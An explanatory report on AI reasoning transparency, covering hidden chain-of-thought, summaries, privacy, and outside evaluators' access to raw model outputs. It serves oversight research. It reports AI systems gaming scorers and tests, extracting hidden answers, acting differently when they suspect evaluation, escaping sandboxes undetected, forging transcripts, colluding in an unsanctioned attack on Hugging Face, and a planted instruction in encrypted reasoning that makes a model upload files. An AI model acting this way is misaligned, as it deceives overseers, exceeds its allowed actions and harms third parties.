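In May 2026, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some of the models that graded replies during training had been able to see the reasoning. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that its monitorability score was unaffected.

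Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, and wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that the model might learn to stop making certain rare statements without any change in its overall monitorability score. In the reviewer's hypothetical example, the accident affects 15,000 out of a million training attempts. The model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15, and receives a lower grade each time. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this general kind at perhaps 3%.

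OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all of them on more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer replied that grading might affect rare admissions differently, and that outsiders can't judge the total amount of training because OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive.

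Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Neither accident happened because users could see raw reasoning. Both companies were already hiding it when they reported the accidents, so hiding reasoning isn't enough to keep it out of training. A company can also show reasoning without training on it, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss with readable reasoning that it had deliberately not optimized. The argument depends on an untested prediction about how companies would react to embarrassment. It is still the strongest argument for withholding, because the damage could be hard to detect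 and would leave the users who had asked for the reasoning with text that told them little. A company that shows reasoning could reduce the risk by promising not to train on it and publishing monitorability results for each model, as Korbak and colleagues recommend for all leading developers.

### Mistaking reasoning for an explanation

Readers may assume that reasoning is a complete account of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this creates a false sense of transparency. They cite cases in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps, doesn't acknowledge it, and still reaches the right answer. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

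Researchers make the same assumption. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems, though both samples are small.

Raw reasoning can also be too long or confused to follow. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He also suggested, as a cynical explanation, that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning because people would have noticed how incoherent it was.

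A summary is no safer to trust than the raw reasoning, because it has the same gaps and the summarizer can add errors of its own. It also looks tidier, and Lim and colleagues found that a neat layout can win readers' trust without helping them find errors. Readers of incoherent raw text can at least tell that something is wrong. Barez and colleagues want people to verify reasoning before relying on it, and do not ask companies to hide it. One way to verify it is to change part of it and check whether the answer changes, which a user who receives only a summary can't do.

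### Debugging and checking the bill

Developers objected strongly when Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning with summaries. VentureBeat quotes users of Google's forum who called the change a "massive regression". One user said they could no longer diagnose problems accurately. Another said they had to guess why the model had failed, and repeatedly tried to fix it in frustration. A third had found the raw text very helpful for adjusting agents that carry out a series of tasks.

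Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. The change was cosmetic in that it did not affect the model's performance, but the complaints came from developers, not users of the app. Kilpatrick acknowledged that some uses require raw thoughts and called restoring them in Google's developer tool "something we can explore." Google's API still returns only summaries.

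The forum posts show that developers missed the text, but nobody seems to have measured how much more slowly they worked without it. Their complaints are believable, given how much reading the reasoning helped monitors. In the kettle case, a developer who wondered why the assistant never offered refunds on cheap items could find the cause in piece 4 within seconds. With only the summary about the 30-day window, the developer might test several wrong explanations first.

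Developers also pay for raw reasoning. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that they paid for every token of o1's thinking without receiving even the summary that ChatGPT users saw. At the price Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 mini, $4.50 per million output tokens, 30 million reasoning tokens cost $135. If a model repeating itself in a loop produced a fifth of those tokens, $27 was wasted, and the developer would see only the total. Comparing the token count with the bill doesn't independently check either, because the provider supplies both. With the raw text, a developer could count the tokens and see what they were used for.

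### Noticing manipulated inputs

An agent that reads web pages or files can come across instructions planted by an attacker. Its reasoning may reveal that it is following them, as in this example from Korbak and colleagues: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A user who saw that sentence in time could stop the transfer, but a summary might report only that the model was making a payment.

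Seeing the raw reasoning would not always help users notice planted instructions. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning reveals an influence less often when the influence comes from a tool result than when it comes from the user. Planted instructions usually arrive through tools. The user also has to be watching, which is unlikely when an agent works for hours.

Encrypting reasoning creates another opportunity for attackers, because users can't inspect the blocks they store. Panfilov and colleagues showed that someone could plant an instruction in an encrypted block and publish it as part of a session for others to continue. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol received such a block and an unrelated request for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script it wrote also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. If the reasoning had been readable, the user or a monitoring program could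 have found the instruction before the session resumed. The providers have since blocked the reported attacks.

### Many readers

Panfilov and colleagues also argue that, for safety alone, letting a provider's many users read raw reasoning would be better than leaving oversight to a small group of researchers. If one reasoning text in 100,000 contains a worrying passage, a team that reads 10,000 texts has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Users who together read a million texts would see about ten.

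A provider's automated monitor can read even more than that, so users are valuable as readers mainly because they are independent and know their own tasks. A monitor may miss a wrong invoice number that the accountant who requested the work would catch. Users can also publish what they find if the company ignores it. But few would read carefully, and many would report odd but harmless passages. More public reports would also increase the pressure to train the reasoning to look better.

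### Private data in hidden reasoning

People who publish records of their work with an AI agent usually try to remove passwords and personal details first, but they can't do this for encrypted reasoning because they can't read it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models and recovered the hidden reasoning. The reasoning contained at least one sensitive item in 328 of the sessions (4.9%).

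The 6,708 sessions included benchmark runs, in which much of the personal information belonged to invented people. In real users' sessions, the researchers found 62 API keys (codes that give access to an online service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other items. A language model labeled the data, so the counts may contain mistakes. People who publish their sessions are not typical users, and the researchers suspect that unpublished logs contain more private data.

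Of 704 items recovered from the reasoning in real users' sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible chat. Some of these may have come from the model's stored memory, and users may have deleted the visible copies of others without being able to delete the hidden ones. The other 640 also appeared in the visible chat, where their owners could have noticed them, but deleting them there would still have left a copy in the encrypted text.

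Asking the agent to clean up a session could make the problem worse, because the model often went back through the conversation in its hidden reasoning and listed the details it was supposed to remove. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex recalled API keys in its reasoning while working out what to delete before a project went public.

This is a strong argument for telling users what the reasoning contains, but they don't need the raw text to protect themselves. They can delete every encrypted block before publishing a session, as Panfilov and colleagues advise when an agent has had access to private information, though anyone who continues the session will then lack the earlier reasoning. Showing raw reasoning also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who received the log could read a password in it. Javaheri and colleagues say one benefit of summaries is that they can keep passwords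 and keys from leaking.

### Options between hiding and showing

Providers could meet some of these needs without showing all raw reasoning to everyone. The four options below answer different arguments.

| Option | Objections to display that it answers | User needs that it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion after each turn | stored confidential or harmful text | privacy | loses the model's notes and an auditor's evidence |
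| Better summaries | harmful details, confidential instructions, much of the training pressure | some debugging, some warning of manipulation | users can't check them |
| Raw text from older models | most of the copying risk, some of the training pressure | many independent readers | may not apply to current models |
| Raw text on request | some of the training pressure and misreading | debugging, billing, warning of manipulation | copiers can open many accounts |

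With deletion after each turn, the provider discards the model's reasoning once it has replied, without storing or returning it. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this and that modern Qwen models have a setting for it. Deletion solves the privacy problem because no hidden text is left to leak, and it removes a place to plant instructions. It does little against copying, since the answers remain available, and it gives users no new information. It would also make an incident discovered a week later harder to investigate. A provider could keep a private copy for investigations, but it would then still be storing users' data.

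Better summaries would help more people. A summary that is more useful to an overseer may also be more useful to a copier, because Javaheri and colleagues found that reconstruction gets easier as the text reveals more. But if they are right that existing summaries already reveal enough for reconstruction, providers would lose little by improving them. A copier also wants the steps of the solution, while a user wants to know which instruction decided the outcome, what the model was unsure of and whether it found anything suspicious in a file. A summary could report those points and leave out most of the mathematics. For the kettle, it might tell the shop's developer: "The item qualified for an exception, but the customer had not asked for a manager." That would have little value as training data, but the shop would have to keep it from customers, and developers would still have to trust the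 summarizer.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Rivals have less to gain from this reasoning, especially once open-weight models have caught up, although Javaheri and colleagues point out that people have also copied smaller closed models. Since an older model's training is finished, an embarrassing passage can't lead the company to change that model, though it might affect how the company trains the next one. Outsiders could then study real examples of reasoning and check old summaries. But newer models' reasoning often reveals less, so a reassuring result from an older model might not apply to them. Providers should also limit the change to new requests, because making existing encrypted blocks readable would expose the passwords in published sessions.

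Developers would benefit most from access to raw text on request. Asimov's Addendum proposes a graduated system in which businesses that use AI for critical work get full reasoning, and researchers and regulators get the access their work requires. It does not call for showing full reasoning to the public, as DeepSeek chose to do with R1. Google's Kilpatrick came close to this position by agreeing that developers have uses for raw thoughts that most app users do not.

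A copier can pose as a developer. If each account could request 100 raw reasoning texts a month, enough to debug many applications, a copier with 24,000 fraudulent accounts could collect 2.4 million a month. That is 240 times the number of transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. A limit would work only if the provider also verified its customers' identities, as OpenAI already does for some organizations before it gives them summaries. Verification would not prevent a developer from posting an embarrassing passage, so some of the training pressure would remain. It could also exclude independent developers, who may need to debug their software as much as large companies do.

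## Giving outside evaluators and auditors raw outputs

Someone trying to copy a model can pose as an ordinary developer far more easily than as an established safety organization. Providers can check who their outside evaluators are, bind them by contract and limit what they take away. Some evaluators therefore already receive raw reasoning that paying developers can't get. But the provider controls how much evaluators see and for how long, and can sometimes stop them from publishing what they learn.

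### Six levels of access

Access ranges from the product anyone can use to the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that make up the model itself.

| Level of access | A question it can answer that the previous level cannot |
|---|---|
| Public application | (Starting point) What does an ordinary user receive? |
| API with summaries | Did a blank reply come from a filter or a length limit? |
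| API with raw reasoning | Did the summary omit a passage in which the model suspected a test? |
| Filters off | What does the model attempt when nothing blocks it? |
| Logs of internal use | How does the model behave in real work, when nobody is testing it? |
| Model weights | Does the model behave differently if a researcher alters its internal activity? |

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave Astra a cybersecurity evaluation and watched for attacks outside the task. The institute turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, because they are meant to block such activity, and simulated every action so that no real system was at risk. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

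Evaluators do not need the provider's consent to test a model with published weights. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from the first half of 2025 that had no company involvement. All three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. During the same months, METR partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic on its evaluations of their models.

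An evaluator can have a later level of access without having all the earlier ones. For example, someone might read the logs of an incident but be unable to send the model new questions. A report should therefore list what access its evaluators had, since "full access" could mean several things.

### METR's tests of unreleased models

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 Thinking in 2025 and could read its reasoning in some of the assessments, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini reviewed 789 runs for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do, and found no clear evidence of it. If the monitor would catch every written plan to underperform, finding none in 789 runs puts the rate of such plans below about 0.4%. The review provided little evidence about whether the model underperformed without writing down a plan.

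People who inspected the runs by hand found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. In one run it correctly named METR's "Fix Embedding" task, but in others it named the wrong evaluation or organization. Someone who saw only the finished work would probably have missed this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that an AI review of the reasoning also caught many cases of cheating.

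METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. OpenAI said, for example, that training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, which METR could not have confirmed from the transcripts alone. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR wrote that it had not verified OpenAI's assurances and assumed they were true. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead evaluators without leaving evidence, but called its evidence for this weak.

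By June 2026, METR was getting more access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received raw reasoning through the API, a "railfree" version of the model and information about incidents inside OpenAI. It tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

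The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An outsider with only the automatic scores would have arrived at the highest figure. METR considers none of these figures robust.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that no ordinary pre-release test can show whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misbehavior better, and that finding out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

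METR did the evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential information, and says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

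### Models that suspect a test

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for hidden goals and deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions. After the training, the models took covert actions much less often, but their reasoning also more often mentioned being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the drop. If evaluators had seen only the models' actions, the training would simply have looked successful.

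UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it acts when it believes the situation is real. An evaluator who cannot see the model's reasoning would not know to discount that behavior.

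The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 escaped from the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

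These figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so they show what the model could do but not how often the released product would do it. A newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT, scored 32% on the same measure. The institute did not disclose who made it, so outsiders can see that a second model shares the problem but can't connect the result to any product they use.

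### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents found a way to message one another during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

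Logs from Hugging Face could show that someone broke in, but not why. The investigators concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

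The investigators also found that raw transcripts can be false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them and found how to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found such substitutions in over 7% of the transcripts. All were small experiments and easy to spot. A more skillful forgery might not have been visible in the transcript, which is another reason to compare transcripts with independent records.

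OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched instead for agents that had used the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could make this check only because they had the message board as well as the transcripts.

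Three people could not read all this text. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would contain almost a billion words, which would take about 65,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and its mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators.

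They could not query the research model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they also could not rerun the test with one condition changed to see whether the attack still happened. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the training that produced the behavior, the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

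According to The Decoder, METR proposes that future investigations also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower investigation first to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Reasons to give access

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. METR's work shows how raw text can help with audits by revealing that the model knew it was being tested, and with investigations by explaining actions that have several possible motives.

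A provider can examine raw outputs itself, and it usually has more data and knows the model better than any outsider. But it also has a product to sell. Outside evaluators can catch mistakes the provider has no incentive to look for, or confirm reassuring conclusions that the public would otherwise have to take on trust. Outside access is particularly useful for reasoning because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, reasoning may contain things that training rewards a model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

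However, Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. If they are right, evaluators who get access to that reasoning may learn less from it each year. This is a reason to grant access soon, and not to let it replace tests of what models do.

### Reasons to limit it

Raw text can reveal trade secrets about how a company trains its models. OpenAI let METR publish no more than 30 passages of raw reasoning from the Hugging Face investigation, although METR's private report to the company had included over 100. OpenAI also withheld some context about how the research model was trained and used, and had part of one agent's name replaced with "[big]". The risk of copying is a weaker reason to withhold raw text from evaluators than from the public, because thirty short passages would be of little use to a rival and an evaluator who reads on the provider's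 computers takes away even less.

**Privacy.** People whose conversations are in a provider's logs did not agree to let an outside auditor read them. An auditor who opened 1,000 sessions would find sensitive items in the hidden reasoning of about 49, based on the rate Panfilov and colleagues found in published sessions. Test conversations written by the evaluator avoid this problem, but they can't show how the model behaves with real users.

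A model without filters is more dangerous to test. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Keeping outside evaluators away would not remove this danger, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. But a provider can reasonably ask how an evaluator will contain the model.

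A striking passage can give the wrong impression of a long transcript. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but this is little evidence of how the other agents behaved. METR was unsure what some passages meant and marked them with angle brackets. An evaluator who quotes a passage should also report how many transcripts contained something similar, and how many people or programs looked for it.

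**Dependence on goodwill.** METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and computing credits, which it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. It also says that knowing its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An accident investigator with legal powers, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, would not have to consider whether the company would invite it back.

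Evaluators also need to be able to talk to a company's staff. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during the investigation. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company says they broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

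These accounts don't establish what the researchers shared or whether the rules allowed it. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less. An access agreement could reduce this problem by listing the topics staff may discuss and naming someone who can quickly decide about any others.

### Compromises

Reading on the provider's premises protects trade secrets well, because the raw text never leaves the building. It suits incident investigations, where the evaluator doesn't know in advance which passages will matter. Time is the main constraint. OpenAI first planned two days for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR's understanding changed substantially on each of its return visits. An agreement should therefore let the evaluator come back with new questions. It should also let the evaluator use an analysis model that did not take part in the incident.

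monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a more lasting version, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific safety claims. One such claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models. No collection of transcripts could establish this, because the uses that the monitors missed might not be in it. The evaluator would need a list of all the places where the models run. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

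For conversations with real users, the evaluator could write a query and have the provider run it on the raw logs. The kettle shop's auditor might ask how many refund conversations had reasoning that mentioned an exception the answer left out. The provider would return only a count. This protects users, but a search finds only what it was written to find, as the first set of Hugging Face transcripts showed.

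The evaluator would also have to trust the provider's count, but could test it by holding 50 conversations about an invented kettle and later asking how many logged conversations mention it. A count well below 50 would show that the logs or the search were incomplete. The provider must not know the kettle's name until the evaluator submits the query.

Redaction works best when readers can see where it happened. METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly braces and noted several of the places where OpenAI had removed details. METR also states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is much better than silent removal, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. A fuller record would give the length of each deleted passage, the reason for deleting it, who requested the deletion, and whether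 the evaluator had read the passage first.

Random spot checks are the easiest way to find out whether reasoning summaries are accurate. The provider delivers all the summaries before the evaluator picks some at random, because a provider that knew which ones would be checked could take more care over them. The provider then reveals the raw reasoning behind the chosen summaries. To let the evaluator detect later changes, the provider could first hand over a digital fingerprint of each raw text, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the text.

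If 5% of summaries omit something important, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one summary in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about 6%, and reaching 95% would take a sample of roughly 3,000. Spot checks can therefore measure common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. It makes sense to take extra samples from around tool calls, where summaries are often missing, and report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

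### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks companies that sign it to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' reasoning where available. It also asks for access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can provide this access through an API or on their own premises, which allows some of the compromises above.

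The code also requires outside evaluations. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that this requirement was kept despite earlier discussions about removing it. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could cover many minor updates. That is sensible if the new model is in fact similar, but the test for similarity relies partly on benchmark scores, which would not reveal that a model had become harder to monitor.

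ALLAI (2025) lists "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among the safety measures that the code suggests. A company could choose a different measure. It could also let only its own staff read the reasoning, and might still count that as transparency.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information and access to models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. An outside evaluator whom a company turns away has no comparable power, but could tell the Commission.

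California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to invite evaluators or show them raw reasoning. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry agree on technical standards and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

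### A statement of observation conditions

Evaluators with very different access can publish results that look alike. A short statement at the front of every evaluation report would let readers see what the evaluators could have noticed. METR's reports already include parts of such a statement, such as notes on independence and lists of unverified assurances. The example below is for an imaginary audit of the kettle shop's refund assistant.

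| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Refund assistant on the shop's website, tested through the API; exact model name and the shop's instructions attached; November 2–6, 2026 |
| Conversations | 400, all written by the auditor; no real customers |
| Reasoning view | Summaries for all 400, of which 31 were empty; raw reasoning for 60 that the auditor chose at random afterwards |
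| Filters | On throughout; the provider's log shows 11 blocked replies |
| Tool logs | API list of calls compared with the shop's database log; 3 calls had no match |
| Cut-off replies | 8 reached the 4,000-token limit; counted separately, not as refusals |
| Withheld, and by whom | The provider removed passages from 3 of the 60 raw texts, citing trade secrets; the auditor did not see them |
| Unverified assurances | The provider states that the model and filters did not change during the test |
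| Review before publication | The provider checked the draft for confidential material and asked for one deletion, marked in the text; it could not veto conclusions |
| Payment and support | The shop paid for the audit; the provider supplied free API credits |

Unknown items should be marked as unknown, not left out. Readers who see "Filters: unknown" can tell that a clean result may be due to a filter, but they get no such warning if the row is missing. When there is too much raw text for one person to read, the statement should also identify the people or programs that read it.

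Suppose the auditor reports finding no case in which the model noticed that a customer qualified for an exception and didn't say so. According to the statement, this finding is based on 57 complete raw texts, not 400 conversations. Even if the auditor would recognize every such passage, finding none in 57 texts means the model could still write one in up to about 5% of conversations.
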